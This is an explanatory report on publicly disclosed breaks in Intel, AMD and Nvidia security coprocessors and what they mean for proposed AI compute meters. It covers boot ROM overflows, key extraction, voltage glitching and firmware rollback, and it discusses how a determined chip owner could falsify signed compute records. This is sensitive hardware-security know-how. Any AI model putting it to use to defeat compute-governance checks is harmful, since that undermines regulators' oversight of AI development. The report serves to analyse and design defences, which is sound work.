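# Breaks in security coprocessors since 2017 and what they imply for metering AI compute

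## Security coprocessors and what a compute meter would need from them

A security coprocessor is a separate processor in a chip or chipset that checks firmware, holds keys and runs code the main processor cannot inspect. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. According to NIST, the US standards institute, firmware is stored in nonvolatile memory, so it remains when the power is off. Intel's coprocessor is the Management Engine, and AMD's is the Platform Security Processor, which AMD now calls the AMD Secure Processor. Nvidia builds several into its accelerators, the chips companies use to train and run large AI models. Since 2017 researchers have publicly defeated protections in products from all three vendors.

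Those breaks matter to AI governance because of a proposed device called a compute meter, which would count an accelerator's work and report the count in signed records. A regulator or treaty partner could read the records instead of taking a developer's word for how much computing it used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Any such meter would depend on a security coprocessor for its keys and signatures, so past failures of these coprocessors suggest how a meter might fail.

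### Why a chip has a second processor

A main processor runs an operating system, drivers and applications from many sources. A flaw in any of them may let an intruder read everything the processor can, including any secret key in its memory. Vendors therefore move the keys and security checks to a smaller processor that has its own firmware and accepts a limited set of commands from the rest of the machine.

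AMD's security coprocessor is an ARM microcontroller inside the main chip that works independently of the x86 cores (Shen and Qin, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). It manages the keys that encrypt memory and isolates a cloud customer's virtual machine from the provider's software. Such coprocessors are common, and *Tock* (2026), which describes an operating system for small processors, lists those in laptops and servers as one of that system's main uses today.

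Simpler parts are easier to secure. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) places the simplest separate chips, such as those in SIM cards, at the highest levels of security certification, but their features and performance are limited. Vendors of servers and accelerators want more features, which require more code. Caliptra, an open-source coprocessor design for data-centre chips, has firmware that handles over 100 commands. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in Caliptra and two other open projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown flaws, 37 of them in Caliptra's command-handling firmware. A flaw could count without a demonstrated attack on shipped hardware, and the total includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further capability,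 such as physical access. An owner who keeps a meter in their own building would normally have that access.

### From boot ROM to signed firmware

Secure boot is a chain in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. The vendor signs its firmware with a private key, the firmware signing key, and keeps that key to itself. The chip needs only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. The chain then runs as follows:

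1. At power-on the coprocessor runs its boot ROM, the first code a processor runs, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon.
2. The boot ROM reads the first piece of firmware and its signature, typically from a flash memory chip outside the processor.
3. It computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. That public key lies in the ROM itself or in fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits in the chip.
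4. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs, loads the next stage and checks it in the same way. If it is not, the boot stops.

The boot chain of Nvidia's H100 accelerator has several links. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces the chain together from driver code, patents and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer, because Nvidia publishes few details. The boot ROM of the chip's Foundation Security Processor checks that processor's firmware, as does a separate controller in products that have one. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the accelerator. The GPU System Processor then starts SEC2, the processor that appears to protect the chip's identity.

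The boot ROM is the only boot stage that a vendor cannot replace with a corrected version. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip as its example of flawed code that no update can fix.

Even correct code can fail if the hardware under it misbehaves. Voltage glitching means briefly disturbing a chip's supply voltage so that the chip makes an error, such as skipping a check. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their study of hardware guarantees for AI, describe the signature check as the usual target, since a chip that skips it will run firmware the vendor never signed. MacDonald and colleagues note that OpenTitan's firmware makes this harder by repeating important comparisons and storing "true" and "false" as longer bit patterns instead of 1 and 0, so that one flipped bit or skipped instruction should not decide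 the outcome.

### Version counters, device keys and attestation

A firmware signature does not normally expire, so secure boot alone would still accept a signed release after the vendor has found a flaw in it and issued a corrected version. Rollback protection stops a chip from accepting these older releases. One common method stores a minimum version number in fuses, which change in one direction only, so the number can rise but never fall. Vendors also use fuses for keys and, in some chips, for small corrections to the boot ROM.

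*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a gap in the version counter. The counter blocks only releases below the number it currently holds, so a chip whose owner never installs the update that raises the number will accept the flawed release indefinitely.

A device key is a secret unique to one chip, or a key derived from such a secret, that the chip uses to prove its identity. Nvidia burns one into the fuses of each H100 during manufacture. Many designs sign statements with a second key, derived from the fused secret and a hash of the firmware about to run. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key and cannot pass for the original.

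AMD ties its newer server keys to the firmware's version number. Write H for a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and *s*₂₅₅ for the root seed inside the chip. The boot ROM computes

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ)

again and again, from 255 down to the version number *v* of the firmware in use. It then passes on only material derived from *s*ᵥ and locks the root seed away. Firmware of version *v* can work out the seeds of lower versions by hashing further. To get the seed of version *v* + 1 it would have to reverse H. An intruder who controls an old release therefore cannot sign as a newer one. All of this depends on the secrecy of the root seed, since anyone who has *s*₂₅₅ can compute every other seed in the chain.

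An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. Gu and colleagues traced how an outside verifier checks one from an Nvidia H100. The verifier collects five certificates that link the chip's signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It then checks the signature on the attestation report and compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values from Nvidia. A report that passes these checks establishes which code the chip loaded, but not that the code is free of flaws.

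### A compute meter in four steps

A simple meter would combine these parts in the following way.

| Step | What happens | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | A circuit in the accelerator adds up its work | No work escapes the count, and nobody can lower or reset it |
| Coprocessor reading | The security coprocessor reads the counter at intervals | Only approved firmware runs on the coprocessor, and the value comes from the real counter |
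| Signed record | The coprocessor signs the count, a sequence number and the chip's identity with the device key | The key stays secret, and an old record cannot pass for a new one |
| Outside verifier | A regulator or inspector checks the signature and the firmware version | The verifier knows which chips exist and which keys and versions to accept, and notices missing records |

The designer of a compute meter must first choose what to count. Petrie's design counts clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. Floating-point operations would be closer to what AI regulations measure, and the H100 already has counters for them, as well as for memory accesses and power. Ansari considers these existing counters the easiest starting point but the weakest against an adversary, because Nvidia built them for debugging and they are accessible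 through firmware interfaces.

Metering through performance counters also conflicts with the H100's confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's work from whoever runs the machine. According to ACM Queue, the hardware switches off all performance counters in that mode because an observer could use them to infer what the customer is computing. NVIDIA confirms this in its description of the chip. A separate developer mode supports performance debugging, and its use shows up in the attestation report. Metering confidential work would probably require counters that the coprocessor can read but the host cannot.

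Protecting the count on its way to the coprocessor is a physical problem as well as a software one. Petrie warns that an owner might interfere with the signal wires, and suggests taking several independent readings and checking that they agree. Petrie and Aarne propose power consumption as one such cross-check, because it is hard to falsify without physical changes.

Storage is another constraint. Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, far too few to log every reading. Ordinary flash memory has room, but an owner could copy its contents and restore them later, returning the meter to an earlier reading. The verifier could detect a replayed record if the chip had to include fresh random data from the verifier in its next record.

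Missing records are the hardest thing for a verifier to interpret, because a chip that sends none may be broken, switched off or running with its meter disabled. Someone has to inspect the chip in person, and the inspection is more useful if the hardware is tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying past use, but they think a promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

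### Why the owner is the harder adversary

Most computer security assumes that the owner is on the defender's side. The owner installs updates, watches for intruders and reports thefts. The attacker reaches the machine remotely, through software, and may lose access once someone notices.

A determined owner has the chip, controls its surroundings and benefits from false meter readings. This owner can adjust the power supply, rewrite the external flash memory, cut the network connection and keep every firmware release the vendor has signed. A failed attack raises no alarm, so the owner can keep trying for months and destroy a few chips in the process. The owner can also refuse an update that would fix the flaw the attack exploits.

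Vendors have mostly designed for a different opponent from the one a compute meter would face. Shen and Qin note that the standard security model of confidential computing generally excludes physical attacks. Nvidia's model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, goes further than many. It covers an adversary who can rewrite the accelerator's firmware memory, tamper with traffic between processor and accelerator, and pull the accelerator out of the server, but it excludes one who opens the chip package to probe the connections inside. A product can therefore meet all of its vendor's security claims and still be unsuitable for a compute meter.

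Ansari sorts owners into three tiers by their means. Commercial firms would mostly look for logical flaws in firmware. Well-funded groups in permissive jurisdictions could also use voltage glitching and recover keys by measuring power use. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but editing thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for them. Ansari regards a backdoor planted during design or manufacture as the more serious state threat.

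An owner who wants to appear compliant must also keep any cheating secret. Petrie and Aarne call such an owner a covert adversary, as opposed to an overt one that openly abandons its commitments, and argue that the risk of whistleblowers would keep a corporate scheme small. But their own example, Volkswagen's falsified emissions tests, involved dozens of employees, which suggests that this limit is loose.

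The number of chips an attack works on matters more than its difficulty. A class break is one that, once found, works on every device of the same design. MITRE describes one in Siemens's S7-1500 industrial controllers. Every unit carries the same cryptographic material, so an attacker can use the security chip from one unit to make tampered firmware that another accepts. An owner with 10,000 accelerators gains far more from a class break than from an attack that takes a week of laboratory work per chip.

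The time to public break is the interval from a device's first sale to the first published defeat of a stated protection. It gives only an upper limit on how long the protection holds, because a determined owner may find a break earlier and would have good reason not to publish it.

### Four failures and what repairs them

Four failures would each let an owner falsify the meter's records. They differ in what it takes to put things right.

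| Failure | New firmware | New keys | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign code runs on the coprocessor | Repairs a flaw in updatable firmware | Needed as well if the code could read a device key | Needed if the flaw is in the boot ROM or the circuits |
| A device key leaks | Helps only if the key depends on the firmware version and the root secret is safe | Revocation makes the verifier reject the old key | Needed to replace a secret fixed in the chip |
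| Old firmware is accepted again | Repairs it by raising a working version counter | Version-dependent keys let the verifier detect it | Needed if the chip has no counter or does not enforce it |
| The vendor's signing authority is stolen | Needed, with fresh signatures | Repairs it if the chip can drop the old public key and accept another | Needed if the chip's only public key is unchangeable |

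Foreign code, meaning any program the vendor did not approve, can record any compute count the owner chooses once it runs on the coprocessor. It can also sign that count with a genuine device key, so the verifier sees a valid signature. If the flaw that let the code in is in firmware, an update fixes it. But the update does not protect secrets the foreign code has already read, so the vendor may also have to treat the device key as compromised.

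With a leaked device key, the owner can produce signed records on an ordinary computer, without the coprocessor. A firmware update may not help. On AMD's earlier server processors, the attestation key stayed the same across firmware versions, and later boot stages could read it. Shen and Qin point out that corrected firmware therefore did nothing about a key already taken. Revoking the leaked key's certificate protects the verifier, but the chip can then no longer prove what it has done. Revocation also requires the verifier to learn of the leak.

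Reinstalling old firmware brings back flaws that the vendor has already fixed. The verifier can put some pressure on an owner who will not update by rejecting records from any firmware version below a stated minimum. This works only if the chip cannot report a false version, which AMD's hash chain is meant to ensure.

Theft of the vendor's signing authority has the widest reach of the four, because every chip that accepts the stolen key would run firmware written to undercount. Petrie adds that theft may not be necessary, since an employee of the manufacturer could sign modified firmware or plant a backdoor. A thief who instead obtains the keys the vendor uses to certify device keys can create identities for chips that do not exist. An operating system uses a different credential, a code-signing certificate, to recognise a publisher's programs and drivers. Stealing that certificate lets malicious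 software pass as the vendor's on a personal computer, but does not by itself let anyone sign firmware for the chip.

Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation among the chip's protections, so that hardware may already have a remedy for a stolen firmware signing key. But if the remedy arrives as an update, an owner who holds the stolen key can choose not to install it. The verifier would then need proof that the chip no longer accepts the old key, and that proof could not depend on firmware the owner can sign with it.

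## Unsigned code on Intel's Management Engine, from 2017

Intel's Management Engine is a small computer inside the chipset, the companion chip that connects the main processor to most other devices. Since 2017, researchers at Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, have run their own code on the engine and copied its boot ROM. On some low-power models, they also recovered the keys from which the engine derives its other keys. Intel disputes how much these results matter, mainly because most of them require physical possession of the machine, which an owner who wanted to falsify a compute meter would have.

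Servers and low-power chips have their own versions of the engine, called Server Platform Services and the Trusted Execution Engine. Intel later renamed the main version the Converged Security and Management Engine. The versions have enough in common that one flaw has often affected all of them.

### The engine's place in the chipset

Almost all traffic between the main processor and external devices passes through the chipset, so the engine can reach nearly all the data on the computer. The engine also starts the main processor and manages its power, according to *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a Positive Technologies article by Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy. The engine has its own processor core, boot ROM and operating system, and can keep working while the main processor is off.

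Several of Intel's security features depend on the Management Engine. Boot Guard checks the signature of the BIOS, the firmware that prepares the main processor to load an operating system. Platform Trust Technology protects secrets such as disk-encryption keys. On business computers, the engine also runs Active Management Technology, which lets an IT department control a machine over the network and includes a complete web server.

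Owners who distrust the engine cannot delete its firmware, because the computer does not start if the boot ROM finds the firmware missing or damaged. A project called me_cleaner removes as much of the firmware as it can, but the computer may then shut down after about half an hour.

For years few outsiders could study the firmware, because earlier versions ran on an unfamiliar type of microcontroller. Version 11, in chipsets sold from 2015, moved to a core based on Intel's old 486 processor, so researchers could use ordinary tools for analysing PC programs. Intel still compressed the code with undisclosed tables, which Positive Technologies had to reconstruct. Intel built version 11 on MINIX, an operating system created by Andrew Tanenbaum, who complained in an open letter that nobody at Intel had even told him about its release (The Register, *Intel's management engine*, 2017).

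The engine's public security record before 2017 looked good. In their Black Hat Europe slides, *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, Ermolov and Goryachy counted only one flaw in twelve years that had let anyone run arbitrary code on the engine, which Alexander Tereshkin and Rafal Wojtczuk had presented in 2009. A year later, Vassilios Ververis described a way around the login of Active Management Technology. Ermolov and Goryachy thought the firmware's code generally resisted an attacker who could rewrite the flash memory. They had found errors in how it read signed data, but nobody could exploit them without Intel's private key. The record probably looked good partly because few people were able to examine the engine.

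### An empty login and a hidden switch

In May 2017 researchers disclosed that the password check in Active Management Technology accepted an empty login string. An attacker needed only network access to a machine with the feature switched on. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2017-5689, had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Paganini (2018), in *Experts published a PoC code for Intel Management Engine JTAG flaw*, reports that it affected nine years' worth of chipsets.

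Paganini calls it a remote code execution flaw, while Ermolov and Goryachy class it more narrowly as an authentication bypass. Their classification fits the mechanism better, because an intruder gained the extensive powers that Active Management Technology gives an administrator but did not get their own program onto the engine. New firmware could fix the flaw.

A discovery in August 2017 gave owners some control over the engine. Ermolov, Goryachy and their colleague Dmitry Sklyarov found an undocumented setting in configuration files from Intel's tools for computer manufacturers. Its label referred to the High Assurance Platform, a security programme of the US National Security Agency. With the setting on, the engine initialises the hardware and lets the main processor start, then waits in a loop without launching most of its own programs. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret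 kill switch* (2017) dates the announcement to 28 August.

Intel confirmed the connection in a reply that Positive Technologies printed, saying it had made the modification at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customers were evaluating the government programme. Intel added that it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

The "kill switch" stops the engine only after the boot ROM, the kernel and the module that brings up the hardware have run, so a flaw in any of them remains exploitable. The setting also changes Boot Guard's policy in a way the researchers could not determine. Pearson (2017) described the engine as "limited but NOT disabled" in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a post to the mailing list of coreboot, an open-source firmware project.

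The switch's setting is stored in flash memory, which an owner can rewrite, and it stops the programs that start late. If a compute meter were one of those programs, the owner could turn it off using a feature the vendor had built in.

### How a settings file got past signed firmware

The flaw that let researchers run unsigned code was in the bring-up module, the first ordinary program that the engine's kernel starts. Early in the boot, the module read a stored file of settings for the trace hub, a debugging circuit that records signals inside the chip. It copied the file into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. This allowed a buffer overflow, in which the excess data overwrites neighbouring memory, including values that determine what the program does next.

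Signed firmware did not prevent this because the signature covered the code but not the settings file. Intel had left that file unsigned because computer manufacturers choose the settings. Each stage of secure boot worked as designed. The boot ROM verified the signature on Intel's firmware and ran it, but the firmware then mishandled the unsigned file.

The engine had two common defences against overflows. The first places a random value in memory next to the data and stops the program if the value has changed by the time the function ends. Ermolov and Goryachy took control before that check ran. The second prevents the processor from executing anything stored in the data area, so they chained together fragments of Intel's own code that were already in memory. They then exploited a weakness in the engine's permissions. A program allowed to start other programs could start one more privileged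 than itself, and the bring-up module had that permission.

The attack required write access to the engine's own area of the flash memory. Someone with physical access to the computer could write to the flash chip directly. Software could sometimes do it too, if the manufacturer had left the area unlocked. An attack over the network was possible only in narrow circumstances, for example if Active Management Technology was on, the attacker could log in to it, and the BIOS permitted rewriting the flash. The attacker could use the empty-login flaw to log in.

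The consequences went well beyond running a test program. Ermolov and Goryachy report that they:

- switched on hardware debugging for the engine;
- copied out the boot ROM;
- extracted two of the engine's platform keys;
- bypassed Boot Guard;
- turned on Active Management Technology on computers sold without it.

Hardware debugging lets an engineer pause a processor, read its memory and change what it does. It once needed special equipment, but on recent Intel chips it works over a USB port. On 8 November 2017, Goryachy announced full access to the engine through USB debugging. In August 2018 the team published a working demonstration for a compact PC with an Apollo Lake processor, one of Intel's low-power designs. The last item in the list is a small precedent for compute governance, because it shows someone who has the hardware overriding a restriction that the vendor had enforced through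 its security coprocessor.

### INTEL-SA-00086

Intel (2017) published advisory INTEL-SA-00086 and corrected firmware on 20 November. The researchers' report had prompted the company to review the engine's security more broadly, and the advisory covers eight flaws.

| Flaws | What an attacker could do | Firmware affected | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-5705, 5706 and 5707 | Run arbitrary code | Management Engine 11.0, 11.5, 11.6, 11.7, 11.10 and 11.20; Server Platform Services 4.0; Trusted Execution Engine 3.0 | Local |
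| CVE-2017-5708, 5709 and 5710 | Read privileged content from an unauthorised process | The same versions | Local |
| CVE-2017-5711 | Run code with the rights of Active Management Technology | Management Engine 6.x to 11.20 | Local |
| CVE-2017-5712 | The same | Management Engine 6.x to 11.20 | Network, with administrator rights |

The first row covers the three versions of the overflow that Ermolov and Goryachy found. It affected sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors, several Xeon server families and some Atom, Pentium and Celeron chips. Intel's full list of affected processors goes back to the first Core generation because it also includes older flaws in Active Management Technology. Intel planned no update for firmware versions 6 and 7, which it had stopped supporting.

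Positive Technologies probably reported the flaw to Intel on 27 June 2017, the date given in the slides. Positive Technologies' *Buffer Overflow in Intel Management Engine* (2017) gives 26 July, but the slides also record that Intel asked for a demonstration on 5 July and acknowledged the flaw on 17 July. If so, the patch came nearly five months after the report. The researchers explained the details publicly on 6 December, about two years after the first affected chips went on sale.

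Intel fixed the overflow, but according to the slides, its corrected firmware kept the memory layout that had let the researchers evade the first of the engine's defences. A later overflow of the same kind might therefore have evaded that defence in the same way.

Intel also warned that an attacker could impersonate the engine and so undermine its attestations. An update cannot protect a key that someone has already copied, so for full recovery Intel also required the machine to obtain new keys.

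### New keys and old firmware

Intel (2020) later explained how a machine gets new keys, in a white paper about a different flaw. Every chip has a chipset key, a random 256-bit secret that Intel generates and stores in fuses. The boot ROM derives the engine's other keys from it with HMAC-SHA256, a one-way hash function that also takes a key. Write *C* for the chipset key and *v* for the security version number of the firmware that the ROM has just checked. The key for obtaining replacements, which Intel calls the provisioning key, is then

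*P*ᵥ = HMAC(*C*, label, *v*)

where the label is a fixed text that keeps this key different from others made from *C*. The ROM hands over *P*ᵥ and locks *C* away before any firmware runs. When Intel issues a corrected release it raises *v*. Its server then delivers a new attestation key in a form that only the newer firmware can unlock, and Intel can revoke the old key. As with AMD's chain of hashed seeds, an intruder who controlled the old firmware cannot compute the key that belongs to the new release.

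The scheme replaces keys, but it does not by itself stop anyone from reinstalling old firmware. According to the researchers' slides, Intel's update "doesn't help because ROM allows ME downgrading". Positive Technologies (2017) made the same point in its press release on the day of the talk. Anyone who can write to the engine's part of the flash can reinstall a vulnerable release and exploit it again.

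Intel's white paper confirms this for much of the affected hardware. It lists which chips can enforce rollback protection in hardware, and in several families none can.

| Processors | Affected by the 2017 overflow | Rollback protection in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Skylake and Kaby Lake | Yes | None |
| Xeon Scalable servers (the Purley platform) | Yes | None |
| Denverton, a low-power server chip | Yes | None |
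| Apollo Lake | Yes | Present, if the computer maker enabled it |
| Gemini Lake | No | Present, if the computer maker enabled it |
| Coffee Lake and Whiskey Lake | No | Present, if the BIOS supports it |

The owner of any machine in the first three rows could therefore restore vulnerable firmware after the patch, and the chip would accept it. Where protection exists but depends on the computer maker, whether the owner could do this was settled before the machine reached its buyer.

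A remote verifier could still detect the rollback if it accepted only new attestation keys and checked for revoked ones, because the restored firmware could not obtain the new key. But Intel's scheme uses Enhanced Privacy ID signatures, which prove that a chip belongs to a group, and a compute meter would need signatures that identify the individual chip. This detection also depends on *C* remaining secret.

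### A gap in the boot ROM

The next serious flaw, CVE-2019-0090, put *C* at risk. Intel (2019) first listed it on 14 May 2019 as one of thirteen flaws in a quarterly advisory, which rated its severity at 7.1 and said that exploiting it required physical access. An Intel partner had found it first, and Positive Technologies then reported it independently. In March 2020 its researchers announced that the error was in the boot ROM and that no firmware update could fix it.

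The chipset contains other small processors besides the engine, such as one that handles motion and light sensors. A hardware gate controls which of them can read or write the engine's private memory. On the affected chips, this gate was open whenever the engine came out of a reset and stayed open for several hundred microseconds, until the boot ROM closed it. During that interval, another processor in the chipset could read the engine's memory or tamper with the ROM's work, even though the ROM's code was running as Intel had written it.

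All the chip families in the table above have this flaw. Intel corrected it in later designs, including Ice Lake, where the gate starts closed. For older chips, it issued firmware that stops the other processors from reaching the engine during the dangerous intervals. On the Coffee Lake generation, this firmware blocks their access before the engine sleeps or resets and restores it once the gate has closed. The workaround relies on the firmware of a separate power-management controller.

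An update that works around a ROM flaw also protects a machine only while it stays installed. According to Intel's white paper, the latest firmware on most affected systems can prevent the known attacks "except for physical rollback" to the releases that had the 2017 overflow. Reinstalling old firmware on those machines would remove the workaround and bring back the overflow, which can be used to run code on the engine.

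### What the researchers had shown by 2020

Reports in March 2020 claimed more than the experiments had shown. TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn* quotes the team as saying that the scenario Intel's engineers "perhaps feared most is now a reality". Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* warned that a local attacker could extract the chipset key without anyone being able to detect the theft, decrypt a computer's data and pass off another machine as the victim's.

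The demonstration was narrower because, according to Intel, the researchers used a machine whose manufacturer had not completed the final locking steps before shipment. They could therefore load their own firmware onto the sensor processor, and from there they reached the engine's memory while the gate was open. They also copied the boot ROM of that generation, Cannon Lake.

The researchers had not extracted the chipset key. The fuses store it encrypted under a second key, which Intel calls the fuse encryption key and which is the same in every chip of a family. *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020), an item on the Linux news site LWN.net, quotes the researchers' statement that forging attestations would require this family-wide key too, and their warning about it was a prediction.

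Dark Reading's *Physical Flaws* reported at the time that Positive Technologies had built a working attack for CVE-2019-0090 and was withholding it. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, published in 2025, says the attack was unstable because it depended on winning a race during start-up. The researchers found it difficult to read the encrypted keys this way and turned to another flaw. They have therefore not published a demonstration of chipset key theft through CVE-2019-0090.

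Another of their forecasts was more accurate. Ermolov told TechTarget that Intel's patch had closed only the route through the sensor processor and that he expected others. In June 2020 Intel added another route to its white paper, CVE-2020-0566, which allowed access through a USB debugging connection on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake.

In its reply, Intel stressed that the researchers had physical access to the machine and that its manufacturer had skipped recommended steps. It added that the attack put only one system's keys at risk and did not affect some security features in the main processor. These are fair points about the danger to an ordinary laptop user, whose attacker would first have to get hold of the laptop.

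They offer less assurance against a determined owner. Intel writes in the white paper that it can no longer renew the attestation keys securely if the boot ROM is compromised. Under the formula, someone who has *C* can compute *P*ᵥ for every *v*, including versions that Intel has not released yet, so they can collect each replacement key as it arrives, even if Intel raises the version number.

According to Intel, the flaw endangers Node Manager, a server feature that controls a machine's power use and reports measurements of it. During an attack, Intel says, "Telemetry data are not trusted." Node Manager is the closest thing in the engine to a compute meter. One proposal is to check a meter's count against power consumption, but if both readings pass through one security coprocessor, a single break can falsify both.

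### Keys from low-power chips

The researchers turned to CVE-2021-0146, which Intel (2021) disclosed on 9 November 2021. It affects Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Denverton, inexpensive chips used in small computers, cars and other embedded systems (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Low-power Chips Hit by New Security Flaw*). Someone with physical access could activate debugging functions while the chip was running. Intel employees developed a working demonstration for Gemini Lake, so the evidence for the flaw does not come only from the researchers.

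A chip that enters debugging mode should withhold its production secrets until it is completely switched off. The researchers bypassed this rule by voltage glitching. They made the chip's own voltage regulator disturb the circuit that tracks the mode, so the circuit reported a normal, locked state while changes made during debugging stayed in force. Positive Technologies says the attack did not require an external power supply or changes to the circuit board. Defences that look for an opened case or a soldered wire might miss such a glitch.

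This gave the researchers each chip's secrets in encrypted form. The family-wide key that protected them sat in a separate hardware store, which was supposed to let the engine use keys without reading them. In March 2025 Positive Technologies reported a way around this protection. The cryptographic circuits protect a stored key fully only when the firmware marks it as secure, and Intel's firmware had not marked this one. The researchers recovered and published the keys for Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake.

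These results confirm, for two chip families, what the team had only predicted in 2020. Recovering the family key is a class break, because one success works for every chip in the family. The encrypted chipset key differs from chip to chip, so an attacker must still extract it from each machine. But Positive Technologies describes a process that requires no soldering or other physical changes, which suggests that an owner of many machines could repeat it at moderate cost. Its press release also lists Denverton as open to complete compromise, although the technical report shows recovered keys only for the other two families.

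The family key also protected against laboratory attacks. A skilled team with an electron microscope can see which fuses the manufacturer has burnt, though this destroys the chip. The fuse data is encrypted, so the image is useless without the family key. Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake have permanently lost this protection because it is part of the hardware.

Ermolov argues that newer Intel chips store the family key with the same weakness, though he has not demonstrated extracting the key from one. If he is right, an attacker could exploit the weakness after finding a new way to run code on those chips' engines. He also infers from the boot ROM that a special debugging module signed by Intel could read the secrets on any machine. He calls this a backdoor, though he has never seen the module. Such a module would give an insider at the vendor another way to undo a compute meter's protection.

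### Intel's answer in 2025

In *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025), an announcement dated 3 April, Intel maintained its earlier position that it had already mitigated all the vulnerabilities in question and that systems with current firmware and properly completed manufacturing steps were not susceptible. The researchers had physical access to machines that lacked the updates and the recommended locks. Positive Technologies had also claimed a new route on Apollo Lake that did not depend on the older flaws, which Intel attributed to a manufacturing step the computer maker had skipped. Positive Technologies complains that Intel rejected its report.

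Both accounts can be accurate because they concern different adversaries. Intel's conditions protect someone who installs updates and keeps strangers away from the machine, but a determined owner does neither. The only Intel safeguards that constrain such an owner are those the computer maker has fixed in hardware, chiefly the fuses and the rollback protection. The lock on the flash memory restricts software running on the computer, but not a person who writes to the flash chip directly.

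Intel tells customers to make sure that the manufacturer enabled "hardware-enforced" version control, but some of the chipsets at risk may not support it. Intel's list of potentially affected products includes the 100, 200 and C620 series, which appear to be the Skylake, Kaby Lake and Purley parts for which the 2020 white paper lists no rollback protection in hardware.

### The 2024 and 2026 claims about SGX

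Related claims concern Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of the main processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and attests to it with keys separate from the Management Engine's. On 26 August 2024 Ermolov announced that he had extracted one of SGX's root keys. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* described the extraction as genuine but of little practical significance. Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was still encrypted and that, even if decrypted, it would endanger only the individual system. Among the chips vulnerable to this method, only the Gemini Lake family supports SGX.

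Intel (2022) originally covered CVE-2021-33150, another way to activate debugging functions through physical access, which affects a wide range of Core processors and server chipsets. On 1 April 2026, Intel learned from social media that researchers claimed to have extracted an SGX key specific to one device. In response, it revised the advisory on 8 April, adding CVE-2026-20709 and crediting Ermolov. Intel describes this flaw as the use of a default cryptographic key in the hardware of some Gemini Lake processors.

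Intel's wording does not confirm that extraction or make clear whether the default key is the encryption that Intel said in 2024 an attacker would still need to break. However, the assigned flaw and its high rating for loss of confidentiality suggest that Intel took the claim seriously. The flaw affects only three series of low-power Gemini Lake processors, the Celeron J, Celeron N and Pentium Silver. It is separate from the attacks in which researchers took attestation keys from Intel's server processors.

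For both flaws, Intel offers guidance but "will not be providing additional mitigations". It asks manufacturers to enable version control, and users to install current firmware and prevent unauthorised physical access. Intel also planned to add a reference to the advisory in the online service that certifies SGX keys. A verifier that still receives attestations from Gemini Lake chips would have to decide for itself whether to accept them.

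## The Tegra X1 boot ROM flaw of 2018 and the chips that followed

Nintendo built its Switch games console around Nvidia's Tegra X1, a system on a chip that combines a main processor, a graphics processor and several small controllers on one piece of silicon. In April 2018 two groups of hobbyists published ways to run any program on the console from the moment it starts, using an error in the chip's boot ROM. The flaw worked on ordinary shop-bought consoles, whereas Positive Technologies demonstrated Intel's boot ROM flaw on a machine whose maker had left out some locks.

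### The recovery mode and the unchecked length

A small ARM core called the Boot and Power Management Processor runs the X1's boot ROM. The ROM normally loads the next boot stage from the console's storage and checks its signature. It instead enters a recovery mode if it finds nothing valid in storage, if someone holds certain buttons, or if earlier software has requested it. The chip then waits for commands over USB. Manufacturers use this mode to install a device's first software and revive devices that no longer start.

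Every finished product keeps the recovery mode. According to *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018), this mode accepts only signed commands, so it should have been as safe as the normal boot route. Katherine Temkin belonged to ReSwitched, a group that studied the Switch.

The flaw was in how the ROM handled routine USB requests. Each request specifies the most data the computer will accept, and the device should send that amount or the amount it has available, whichever is smaller. For a few kinds of request, the ROM copied the full amount requested, regardless of how much it had available. One of these requests needs only a two-byte reply, but the computer could request up to 65,535 bytes. The ROM would then copy far more than its buffer could hold and overwrite the addresses that determine which code runs next.

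The signature check did not prevent this, because the ROM loaded a recovery command and all its attached data into memory before checking anything. An attacker's program could therefore already be in memory when the oversized copy happened. The ROM never reached the check, which had no known error.

The Tegra X1 flaw was a buffer overflow, like Intel's 2017 flaw, but the X1's boot ROM had neither of the two defences the researchers had to bypass on Intel's engine. Temkin supposes Nvidia left such defences out to keep the ROM small and simple.

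The ROM blocks access to the chip's secrets just before it starts the next boot stage. The attack took control before that point, so an attacker could read the keys in the fuses, copy the ROM and start the main processor with the highest privileges.

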